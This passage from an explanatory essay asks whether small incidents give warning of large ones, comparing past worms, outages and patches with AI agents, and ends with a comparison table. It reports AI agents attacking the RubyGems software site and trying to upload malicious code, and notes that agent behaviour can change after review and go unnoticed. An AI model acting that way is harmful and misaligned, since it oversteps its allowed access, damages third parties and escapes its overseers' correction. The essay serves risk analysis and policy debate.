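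Small incidents would usually come first even if they gave no useful warning of large ones. If 1 incident in 100 is large, the chance that the first ten are all small is 0.99^10, or about 90%. People who expect a sudden catastrophe would therefore expect small failures before it. The early incidents of 2026 fit the continuity hypothesis, but they hardly favor it over the expectation of a sudden catastrophe.

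In two earlier cases, one attack gave warning of the next, but many people did not act on it in time. A badly written version of Code Red spread slowly for a week before the corrected one infected 359,000 computers. WannaCry struck in May 2017, and NotPetya used the same Windows flaw the following month. Guan and colleagues note that a patch had been available for months before either attack.

CrowdStrike had no small failures to warn it before its outage, since four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Early phone viruses, by contrast, seemed to be the start of an epidemic that never came. The presence or absence of small failures is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a large one will follow.

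Kapoor and Narayanan cite reports that OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes free software, and tried to upload malicious code. 字母榜 dates the attack to May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and notes that RubyGems had not confirmed who was responsible. The public first heard of the connection in September. If the reports are right, a smaller failure came before the larger one, but outsiders learned its cause too late to use it as a warning.

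Continuity helps only if people can respond in the time between the warning and the disaster. Incident response took about 15 years to develop after the Morris worm, while Amodei's forecast allows a year at most. To speed up the response, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do and favor standards for how the companies organize safety work. Both measures could push a company to investigate a strange message between agents before it leads to a break-in at another company.

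### The earlier cases compared with AI agents

The table compares each earlier case with AI agents. The last column shows how the differences are likely to change the scale of incidents from what the earlier case alone would suggest.

| Earlier case | Cause shared with AI agents | Main differences | Likely effect on scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris worm | An experiment escapes its maker's control | Agents can change their methods, and far more depends on networks | Larger |
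| Incidents reported to CERT | Automation removes the limits of human effort | Agents can also choose targets and methods | Larger; early rates are a poor guide |
| Windows worms | Shared flaws and slow patching | Agents can attack varied systems, but reasoning takes time and computing power | Wider reach, slower spread |
| SQL injection | Software confuses data with commands | Prompt injection has no complete fix, but a few providers can improve many agents | Larger where agents have broad access |
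| Smartphones | Users install add-ons from strangers | Agents need wider access, and their behavior can change after review | Larger |
| Cloud services | One company can repair or disrupt many customers' systems | Retraining a model is less certain than changing a setting, and bad behavior may go unnoticed | Larger if the provider is slow to notice |
| Connected devices | Nobody can force owners to make repairs | Malicious users of open-weight models will refuse repairs, but agents need more computing power | Uncertain |
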